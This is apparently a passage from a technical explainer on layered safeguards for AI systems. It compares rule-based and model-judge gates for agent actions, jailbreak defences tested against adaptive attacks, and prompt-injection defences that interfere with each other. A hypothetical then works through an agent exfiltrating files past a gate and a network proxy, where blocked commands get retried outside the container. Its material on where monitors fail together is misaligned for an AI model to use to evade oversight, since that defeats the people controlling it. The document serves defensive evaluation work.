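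Some actions may be hard to judge because the text leaves out what a judge needs to know. Yang's June report gives the example of a command that reads a stored password, where an engineer fixing a fault and a thief might type the same command. The report uses this example to show the limits of rules, but it applies equally to a judge that sees only the text.

Giving a judge more context may therefore help more than adding another judge. Anthropic gave Claude Code's classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository is public or private. Together with other changes, this cut its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

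### Where the rules' advantage shrinks

The external collection is the best guide to how the rules perform in an area they haven't been adapted to, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in it. They also flagged 22.4% of the safe ones, according to Yang's June report, while the three strongest judges in that report flagged between 0% and 7%. This difference matters because, when any gate can stop an action, adding a gate can add false alarms but can't remove any.

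Even if its errors are fully independent, a gate that misses 52.9% of dangerous actions catches only about half of those the other gate misses. Haiku caught roughly that share of Opus's misses across all three collections combined. In line with this, the rules and a judge rarely did better than two judges on the external collection. They let fewer dangerous actions through in only one of 12 comparisons when Yang counted escalations as misses, and in none when he counted them as catches. An operator in an unfamiliar area therefore has little reason, except cost, to prefer the default rules to a second judge.

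The external collection may also be too easy for the judges. A language model helped write it, and Yang kept only the actions on which a human checker agreed with the original label, discarding 31 of 224. Unclear cases, which may be harder to judge, are therefore underrepresented.

All the gates did badly on RedCode-Exec, another team's test set. Yang used 558 risky pieces of shell code and counted escalations as misses. The rules missed 77% and the judges 60–73%. On a scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the original collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the rules still overlapped less with a judge than judges did with each other. Most of the overlap between the rules and the judges seemed to come from cases that were hard for both, as expected when most cases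 are hard for every gate.

Changes in the models had less effect on the pattern. Yang found that in 50 of 112 batches the provider had answered with an older version of Opus than the one requested, and usually only the log showed it. He then repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Claude judges. If escalation counts as a catch, Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21. Under the stricter scoring, pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. Evidently, individual miss rates can change a lot between versions while the difference between the two kinds of pair remains.

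### What "no correlation detected" allows

These results don't establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang found no significant correlation between their misses in the three original collections, but there were few joint misses. The rules and Opus both missed seven cases, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is almost twice the rate expected if they failed independently.

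Yang also ran two tests designed to show independence, with the pass marks fixed before he calculated the results. The main one used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the rules miss an action the judge missed with the odds that they miss one the judge caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and a pair passed if its ratio was clearly between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after the standard correction for running several tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with any ratio from 0.31 to 10. Three of the four pairs had results too uncertain to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

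The other test required only that φ be below 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, even though their misses were clearly correlated. Yang had planned for this possibility and discarded the test. Reporting the failures makes the rest of the results more credible, especially since Yang also developed the rules.

The evidence is good enough for an operator to prefer pairing a model judge with fixed rules in areas the rules cover, but too weak to justify relying on a combined miss rate calculated by multiplying their individual rates.

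The measurement also doesn't include an attacker who adapts. Somebody who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, so the rules will miss it every time. Only the judge is left to catch it, and the attacker can try to mislead the judge through the same text. Yang therefore warns operators not to treat a value of n near 2 as protection against attacks aimed at what both gates miss.

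## Seven safeguards around one language model

Yang tested gates on actions written in advance, so no attacker could react to what the gates caught. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of safeguards against attacks that do react. These safeguards protect a chatbot's answers instead of checking an agent's actions, but both studies use the same statistic, φ, to test whether stacked defences fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed published their study in August 2026 and revised it in November. Yang compares his results with the first version, and many of its figures have since changed.

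### The safeguards and the two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. They used two automated adaptive searches to try to get the models to comply with 100 harmful requests. The long search typically made 720 attempts per request and the short search 24. They ran each search three times against each safeguard. The table gives the results for Vicuna, along with how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

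| Safeguard | How it works | Long search succeeds | Short search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-text filter | Blocks text made of unusual fragments | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 73% | 21% | 26% |
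| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard classifier | A separate model that checks requests and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal reminder | Adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Altered-copies vote | Answers several altered copies of a request and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Only the guard classifier made a large difference against the long search. The altered-copies vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards left the success rate about the same as with no safeguard. The researchers had set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary requests, so stricter settings might have caught more.

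### Three questions that need separate answers

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who ask whether safeguards fail together may mean any of three things:

- Are the same requests vulnerable when an attacker takes on each safeguard separately?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
- What gets through when an attacker targets the whole stack?

The first two answers can differ. Suppose an attacker tries ten harmful requests against safeguard A, then against safeguard B, and succeeds with the same five each time. Measured by request, φ is 1, the worst possible value. But the attacker had to word each request differently for each safeguard. If B stops all five prompts that got past A, and A stops all five that got past B, then exactly one safeguard fails on each of these ten prompts. Measured by input, φ is −1, and together the safeguards stop all ten.

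Neither number predicts what happens when an attacker targets both safeguards at once. The attacker might find new wordings that beat both for all five requests, or for none. The two-layer identity doesn't help, because it applies to a fixed set of inputs and this attacker would write new ones.

### Whether the same requests are vulnerable

For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard classifier, φ measured by request ran from 0.49 to 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the long search three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, any two runs also tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average φ of 0.620. The values for the pairs are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

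Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to fail together at about 0.62. The highest pair exceeded this control by only 0.026, while the three comparisons that make up the control differed by as much as 0.094. So no pair overlapped measurably more than two runs of one attack on a bare model. The short search led to the same conclusion, with a control of 0.296 and a largest excess of 0.030.

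Pairs that included the guard classifier had much lower values, from 0.01 to 0.11. This is mostly because the guard almost never failed against the long search, which left few failures to correlate with those of the other safeguards.

The control is high because requests vary in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The share due to difficulty was 83% by a second method. Elsewhere it was 48% for the short search on Vicuna and 34% for the long search on Llama 2.

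These results show that a high φ can't by itself prove a shared mechanism, because the attack and the requests can produce one without any safeguards. They don't show that the safeguards fail independently, since a φ near 0.6 is far from zero. They also don't rule out shared mechanisms, because the uncertainty range for a single pair was typically about 0.34 wide, so a modest shared weakness could easily have gone unnoticed.

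The remaining 0.171 isn't proof either, because it could come from the way the benchmark was built or from the automated grader that decided which answers were harmful. The grader was a source of error. It often disagreed with one of the researchers, who relabelled a sample made up mostly of the answers that were hardest for it to grade. With the new labels, though, no pair without the guard was above the control.

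The two probes are the best candidates for a shared mechanism, because both read the same model's internal activity. They had the highest φ of any pair, before and after the adjustment. But on Vicuna neither blocked any of the final prompts that the long search had tailored to it, and the early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text than at recognising harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected that the model, which all seven safeguards protect, would be a common cause of failure. They write that testing this would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

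### Whether two safeguards fail on the same input

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the 800 final prompts from one round of long searches against Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1, which suggests they miss the same attacks.

Neither safeguard blocked anything. Vicuna's answers reached the attacker unchanged in all 800 cases, so both safeguards also had a φ of 1 with the undefended model. The odd-text filter blocked only 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe only 30, so four of the seven safeguards did little or nothing. Someone who measured φ without comparing against the undefended model might try to pair the likelihood filter with a less similar safeguard, when the filter itself needs replacing.

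Counting blocked prompts can also overstate how much protection a safeguard adds. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the model would have refused nearly all the attacks among them without the probe.

These comparisons come from a single round of searches, so they are weak evidence of small differences between pairs, but they show clearly enough which safeguards did nothing.

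### What gets through the assembled stack

An operator who has tested each safeguard alone can estimate the stack's miss rate by counting the requests on which every safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that estimate with the results of a long search of the assembled stack.

| Stack on Vicuna | Estimate from separate tests | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
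| Six, without the guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and odd-text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal reminder | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-text filter and altered-copies vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The estimate was too optimistic for every stack without the guard, and none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a far worse estimate, about 14%, partly because each rate already includes Vicuna's own refusals, so the product counts them six times.

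Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the gap comes from safeguards interacting, but their control suggests a simpler explanation for the pairs. The attack sometimes fails by chance, and requiring it to succeed in two separate runs counts those failures as protection. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on about 74% of requests, and with a φ of 0.62 they both succeed on about 67%. Treating those runs as tests of two safeguards would give an estimate of 67%, although there are no safeguards and the true rate is 74%. The estimates for three of the four pairs are almost exactly 67%.

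The practical advice to attack the assembled stack holds under either explanation. The direction of the error may be less reliable. The study's first version had only one run per safeguard and used different filter settings. In that version, the separate tests suggested that 19% of requests would get through the six safeguards, but a direct attack got none through.

#### Harmless requests

False refusals provide much stronger evidence of interaction. Tested separately, the seven safeguards between them refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Luck in an attacker's search can't explain this, because nobody was attacking and the result was the same in all three runs.

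If the safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, they would have refused about 81 in total. Their separate refusals covered fewer requests than that, so they overlap more than chance would predict. This overlap is good for users, because a request that two safeguards both refuse is lost only once. But combining the safeguards into a stack added more refusals of harmless requests than the overlap saved.

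The harmless requests were close counterparts of the harmful ones, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer refusals. Even so, the full set of safeguards compares poorly with the guard classifier alone, which let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards reduced the attacks let through to about 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%.

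### When one safeguard changes what the next one sees

Most of the seven safeguards only decide whether to block something, but the refusal reminder and the altered-copies vote also change what the model reads. When both are in place, the model receives altered copies of a request together with an instruction that encourages refusal. Testing each safeguard separately doesn't cover this combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes then read internal activity that the other safeguards have already altered. They warn that reordering the same seven safeguards creates a different system, though they tested only one order.

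In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly studied the order of defences. They combined 13 defences against malicious instructions planted in the material that an agent reads, and ran 66 combinations on the same tasks. One stack of four defences cut attack success from 13.3% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 80% to 5%. Much of the security therefore came from the agent being barely able to do anything. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between the defences and six to a single defence.

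In one failure, two of the defences interfered when an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The first defence adds a marker to outside text so that the agent can recognise it. The second removes anything that looks like a command, but skips text shorter than eight characters. The marker made the title long enough for the second defence to inspect. That defence removed "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote only "me". When the researchers reversed the order of the two defences, the agent copied the title correctly.

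Defences can also interfere with each other and weaken protection. In one banking task, one defence added a trusted reminder of the user's request, and the defence that removes commands deleted it all 13 times. In a different stack, the command-removing defence could delete the marks that showed where outside text began and ended. Preserving those marks cut successful attacks from 8 in 240 to none without reducing task completion, though the numbers are small.

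Software faults can have similar effects. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' stored memories, the researchers wrapped four defences around one another, and one could no longer reach the data. It crashed on every question until they fixed it. This was lucky, since a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

### How the attacker changes the answer

Against the long search, the guard classifier cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. Against the short search, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, it cut success only from 22% to 19%, so it seems to have added very little there. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard isn't useless because 81% of the short search's attacks failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard.

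The refusal reminder had the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the long search but was the best safeguard against the short one, cutting its success rate from 22% to 7%. An operator who tested with only one search would have kept the wrong safeguard for the other. The likelihood filter varied even more, blocking all 100 prompts from one simpler kind of attack and none from the long search.

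A measured φ therefore depends on the attacker and the model as well as the safeguards. Fixed test cases like Yang's may make layers look more independent than they are against an attacker who adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend treating an estimate from a weaker attacker as an upper limit on how diverse the safeguards are.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured attack success rates. Their four-defence stack blocked every fixed attack, while a simpler pair of defences let through 0.4%. When they tailored attacks to each complete stack, both let through 8%. The agent still completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks with the simpler pair, but the deeper stack removed nearly all of its usefulness for no measured gain against an attacker who knew the defences.

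#### Old models and newer ones

Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested several models on the same 100 harmful requests. One attack succeeded on 91 requests against Vicuna, 81 against Llama 2 and 12 against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Another attack succeeded on 60 against Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models are harder to jailbreak but still vulnerable.

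Better models might also make φ harder to measure. With no safeguards, the long search succeeded on only about 15% of requests against Llama 2, and the three estimates of the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Alotaibi and Ahmed concede that their method works only when safeguards sometimes fail, and that they have no solution for strong ones. This limitation is serious because operators most need to know about correlated failure when failures are rare.

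Luo and Han found more encouraging evidence that layers can complement each other. Well-chosen combinations of safeguards gave substantial protection with little loss in answer quality. They first discarded the safeguards that damaged answers most and tested only the rest against attacks, which probably explains part of why their results differ from those for the seven-safeguard stack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two classifiers did together. The system averages the two scores instead of letting either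 one block an exchange, so adding a second score doesn't automatically increase refusals.

Those exchanges were fixed in advance, so the lower correlation may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the pair. Human testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking a production version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, and the system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. This shows that a probe and a classifier can work well together against people who adapt, even though each probe on Vicuna blocked nothing once the attack had adapted to it. The result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how independently the two parts fail. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

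## Measuring how independent a stack is

Attacking a whole stack shows how much gets through, but not why. The layers may miss the same cases, one may weaken another, or one may not be running. An operator can tell these problems apart with a few checks on the deployed system.

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent in a container on a virtual machine and uses two layers to stop it from sending company files to outsiders. An action gate, a language model from the same family as the agent's, reviews each shell command before it runs. A network proxy on the same virtual machine lets commands reach only approved domains.

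### What the layers share

The company first lists what both layers depend on.

| Dependency | In the invented stack | What could defeat both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The gate's software and the proxy run on one virtual machine | A kernel flaw that gives the agent control of the machine |
| Configuration | Both read one settings file | A bad edit to the file |
| Credentials | One administrator key controls both | The agent finds the key |
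| Vendor | Different vendors | Nothing obvious |
| Model | Only the gate uses a model | Nothing obvious, though the gate may share the agent's blind spots |
| Operator | One engineer decides which domains to trust | The engineer trusts the wrong domain |

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a similar checklist for power stations. Its guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), covers shared supplies such as electricity, a shared location, and shared characteristics of the equipment. A shared location is easy to overlook in software. The company's two layers run on the same virtual machine, so both would stop if it ran out of memory.

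A shared part can also make separate components look faulty. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a fire at an industrial facility during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and it probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. Engineers should ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure. The same applies to the company's settings file. If a bad edit turned off both layers for one day in every 200, the joint miss rate would average at least 0.5%, however good the layers were on other days.

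How much a shared item matters depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. A fire at one site leaves the others running, and guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one. But if all the servers used software with the same back door, exploiting it on all 13 would take little more effort than exploiting it on one. If corrupting one server could subvert the whole set, extra servers would only give the attacker more places to start.

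Ghanem adds an easily missed dependency, the standard a layer uses to judge an action. The company's gate and proxy work very differently, but both treat the engineer's list of trusted domains as correct, so neither will detect an error in it.

A list like this shows where to look, but not how often the layers fail together. Littlewood and Strigini criticise one paper's claim that a system was safe from common-mode failures because it supported different programming languages and platforms. That support reflects what the designers intended and doesn't show how well the design works.

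### Whether each layer is running

Safety engineers use the term "dangerous undetected failure" for a fault that stays hidden until a test or an emergency reveals it. A containment layer that has silently stopped working is one example. The settings file can't rule this out, because it records only the settings someone requested.

The company therefore needs a test case for each layer that only that layer should stop. It can test the proxy with a command that the gate approves and that sends a harmless marker to an unapproved domain. It can test the gate with a forbidden command that doesn't use the network. It then checks each layer's log to confirm which one acted.

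These checks have to run on the deployed system and again after every update. The log should also record which model version produced each response, since a provider may substitute an older one, as happened in Yang's study.

### The four-way test

The company next prepares a set of attempts to send out a marker file, which contains nothing secret, to a server or account that the company controls. It runs the same attempts with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both. Red Hat's test of Kata and OpenShell covered all of these configurations except the one with neither layer.

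That run identifies attempts that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a missing program, and would otherwise be counted as stopped by the layers. The company drops those attempts and keeps 1,000 that work. The company runs them through the agent's normal software because that software decides what happens after a layer blocks a command.

| Layers on | Attempts that got out, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 |
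| Gate only | 100 |
| Proxy only | 100 |
| Gate and proxy | 52 |

Each layer misses 10% alone, so if the layers were independent, about 10 attempts would get past both. The actual number is 52. To find out why, the company compares the separate runs attempt by attempt, and finds that 30 attempts got past the gate in one run and past the proxy in the other. This overlap divides the joint miss rate into three parts:

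joint miss rate = product + (overlap − product) + (joint miss rate − overlap)

5.2% = 1% + 2% + 2.2%

Correlation accounts for the 2 percentage points, because the layers miss the same attempts even when they run separately. Interference accounts for the 2.2 points, because the proxy stopped those 22 attempts when it ran alone but let them through when the gate was also on.

The company finds the cause of the interference in the logs. When the proxy refuses a connection, the agent's software sometimes retries the command outside the container, treating the gate's earlier approval as permission. Claude Code's allow rules can have a similar effect. To confirm the cause, the company sets the gate to record its decisions without enforcing them, so that all 1,000 attempts reach the proxy. The proxy now misses 12.2% of them, up from 10% when used alone.

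The true φ between the layers is 0.22, and together they are worth about 1.5 of Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers. Someone who had only the last row of the table and the separate miss rates would calculate a φ of 0.47 and might look for a different kind of gate, even though slightly more than half of the excess disappears when the company turns off the retries.

The company can also fix a cause of the correlation. Suppose 25 of the 30 shared misses went through one file-sharing site, which the engineer had approved in the proxy and described to the gate as trusted. If the company removes the site from both lists and nothing else changes, each layer misses 75 attempts and both miss 5. That is close to the roughly 5.6 expected from independent layers, but five joint misses are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 1.2%.

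#### Chance and the source of the test cases

The gate is a language model, so its verdict on the same command may change from day to day, and such changes can look like interference. The company should run each configuration at least twice. If two runs with the same layers differ by about 22 attempts, the interference may not be real.

The miss rate also depends on who writes the attempts, because a gate from the agent's model family may be worst at spotting the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem suggests testing a checker on flaws produced by the system it checks and on flaws from elsewhere, then dividing the first miss rate by the second. If the gate misses 14% of the attempts that the agent's model wrote and 6% of those that people wrote, the ratio is 2.3, and the average miss rate of 10% is too low for the agent that the gate is supposed to check. Ghanem recommends reporting this ratio separately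 for each kind of flaw, because a checker may be independent for one kind and not for another.

Finally, the company should run ordinary tasks in the same four configurations and count how many each configuration wrongly blocks, because otherwise a stack that blocks nearly everything would look excellent.

### Limits that need no assumption

Often an operator has tested each layer alone but never tested them together. If the layers don't interfere, their separate miss rates still limit the joint miss rate:

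max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper limit holds because the cases that get past both layers can't outnumber those the better layer misses alone. The lower limit is above zero only if the layers miss so many cases that some misses must overlap. If two layers each miss 60% of cases, at least 20% must get past both. If each misses 10%, the joint miss rate can be anything from 0% to 10%, so the 1% found by multiplying the two rates is only one possibility.

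Testing by type of attack can narrow this range a lot. Littlewood and Strigini apply the upper limit to each type separately and then average the results. They recommend defining the types by conditions such as network load as well, because a layer may work well in light traffic but badly in heavy traffic. Suppose another company has a gate that struggles with disguised commands and a proxy that struggles in heavy traffic, and that its attempts are evenly split between two types.

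| Type of attempt | Gate misses | Proxy misses | Most that both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised command, light traffic | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| Plain command, heavy traffic | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The average miss rates alone would allow a joint miss rate of up to 10%. Without assuming independence, the results by type limit it to 1%, the same figure that multiplying the averages gives. The method works only if the layers have different weak points and the company has tested enough attempts of each type.

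#### The data-governance book's arithmetic

The same limits show how much a calculated miss rate depends on the layers being independent. In October 2026 Darapaneni and colleagues multiplied assumed miss rates for the layers around their imaginary insurer's assistant. They considered instructions typed by a user and instructions planted in a document. For planted instructions they added a quarantine, in which a model with no permissions reads the document and passes only a structured summary to the main model.

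| Attack | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed instruction | 40%, 30%, 50% | 6.0% | 0–30% |
| Planted instruction | 80%, 95%, 55%, 10% | 4.2% | 0–10% |

The 6.0% for typed instructions depends heavily on the layers being independent. If they aren't, the true figure could be five times as high. The 4.2% depends much less on independence because the quarantine provides most of the protection by itself.

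Darapaneni and colleagues checked their formula by simulating 2,000 requests of each type, and the results agreed to within 1.5 percentage points. The simulation used the same assumed detection rates as the formula, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not test how real layers behave.

The book acknowledges that layers can fail together if they use the same model family or can't read the same language. It adds that an attack on the channel between the quarantined model and the main one would reduce the quarantine design to a single layer. Even so, it calls the arithmetic "still the right starting point", because it shows which attacks have only one control or none. That defence is fair, because gaps in coverage don't depend on correlation, but the joint miss rates that the arithmetic produces need testing.

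The book also calculates that, with both the input and output filters on, its assistant wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests. Discussions of layering often leave out this drawback.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design safety equipment have long had to estimate how often duplicate parts fail together. Many use the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If two similar layers each miss a share p of cases, common causes account for βp, and each layer misses another (1 − β)p independently. Hence

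P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each layer misses 1% and β is 10%, common causes contribute 0.1% and independent misses that happen to coincide add 0.008%. The joint miss rate is 0.108%, about eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give.

| β | Two layers that each miss 1% | Three layers that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
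| 20% | 0.206% | 0.200% |

When β is 10%, a third similar layer barely helps, because whatever defeats the first two also defeats it. The formula gives a β of about 24% for the invented company after it turned off the retries. A third layer with the same weaknesses would cut the joint miss rate only from 3% to 2.5%, while removing the file-sharing site would cut it to 0.5%.

For two equally good layers with low miss rates, β nearly equals φ. With three or more layers, the beta factor is cruder because it assumes that a common cause defeats all of them. Hauge and colleagues note that in practice an event may take out two or three components of a group of four, which the model rules out. The beta factor therefore probably understates the protection added by a third layer that works differently from the others.

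#### Where the values come from

Engineers usually get β from a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The total score gives a β of 0.5–5% for the units that make decisions and 1–10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older method by Humphreys weights eight factors by expert judgement and can give a β from 0.01% to 30%. The UK nuclear industry's standard method also scores eight factors.

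These checklists are useful reminders of what to separate, but their numbers are poorly supported. Hauge and colleagues point out that a designer can improve the separation between components without changing the β that IEC 61508 gives. They also write that the values used in the oil and gas industry came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data.

To get better values, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. The table shows three of their seven equipment groups and includes only dangerous undetected failures.

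| Equipment | Failures | Failures in common-cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | New suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 (24%) | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 (52%) | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 (27%) | 7% | 15% |

The new values are two to four times the old ones, so earlier calculations probably overstated the benefit of duplicate equipment. But the new values are also uncertain. They are well below the raw shares in the third column, which Hauge and colleagues consider too pessimistic because components that failed together did not always serve the same safety function. Some installations had no common-cause failures in equipment that often failed together elsewhere.

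Software is harder still, because checklists written for valves and sensors omit many things that programs share. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the approach to digital control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* and stress the need to identify software-specific attributes. Containment layers seem to have no failure records comparable to those for valves. An operator who uses β should therefore try several values, perhaps from 1% to 30%, and see whether the decision changes.

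ONR warns inspectors that adding redundant equipment doesn't raise reliability indefinitely. It expects nuclear operators to apply and justify a "common cause cut-off", a limit on the reliability they may claim. An agent operator could adopt a similar rule, such as never claiming a joint miss rate below 0.1% unless tests of the whole stack support it.

### How many trials a low miss rate takes

Suppose the invented company wants to show that its repaired stack has a low joint miss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once that chance falls to 5%, which takes

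n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Miss rate to support | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The company could test each of the two layers 300 times, see no misses, conclude that each misses less than 1%, and multiply to get a joint miss rate below 0.01%. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000 because it assumes that the layers miss independently. Without that assumption, the same trials show only that the joint miss rate is below 1%.

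Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years. They conclude that such reliability figures seem attainable because people assume failures are independent.

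Containment tests are much more manageable. If each test takes ten minutes, 30,000 tests take about 208 days on one machine but about two days on a hundred. Whether a company needs that many depends on how often its stack faces a real attack. At a joint miss rate of 0.1%, ten attacks a year give about a 1% chance of an escape, while a million would produce about a thousand escapes. It is better to base the target miss rate on the expected number of attacks than to aim for the lowest possible rate.

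The trials must also differ from each other. Running 100 attempts 300 times each gives less evidence than running 30,000 different attempts, because a fixed rule gives the same result on every repeat.

A repair restarts the count. Engineers have tried to avoid this with models that predict a program's reliability from how quickly testers find and fix its faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program that had to be extremely reliable. The model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

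### Attackers who look for joint failures

A measured miss rate applies to a particular mix of attempts, and attackers choose the mix. Unlike some security engineers, Littlewood and Strigini think probabilities are still useful against deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know when the next successful one will come. But they treat the discovery of a new hole separately from the period that follows, when intruders may use it intensively until somebody closes it.

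Before the invented company removed the file-sharing site, 3% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who picked attempts at random from a similar mix would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 99 tries, and one who then kept using the file-sharing site would succeed every time. The 3% therefore reflects how hard the hole is to find, but is a poor guide to how much damage follows.

Limiting the number of attempts is therefore valuable. If the company halted the agent after ten blocked attempts, the chance of a success in the first ten would be about 26% at a joint miss rate of 3%, and about 5% at 0.5%. Those figures still assume random attempts, but a capable attacker would learn from each refusal.

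Testing by type helps here as well. An attacker who discovers that the other company's gate is bad at catching disguised commands can send only those, but the proxy still misses only 1% of them. The protection is weaker against someone who finds a particular disguised command that the proxy also misses, because a 1% average miss rate can include specific commands that get through every time.

Because the four-way test uses fixed attempts, it can show only whether layers miss the same inputs, which is one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's three questions. The company also needs testers who can adapt and who attack the assembled stack, preferably with more than one method, since the guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study held up well against only one of the two searches.

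Even a good set of tests loses value once attackers know it. Ghanem advises operators to keep their test cases secret, replace them regularly, and measure again whenever either side changes its model or vendor.

Littlewood and Strigini don't expect precise forecasts from such measurements. They think extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They see more value in comparing designs in ways that hold over a wide range of assumptions. The company can't know that its joint miss rate will stay at 0.5%, but closing a route that both layers leave open is very likely to help more than adding a third layer that also leaves it open.
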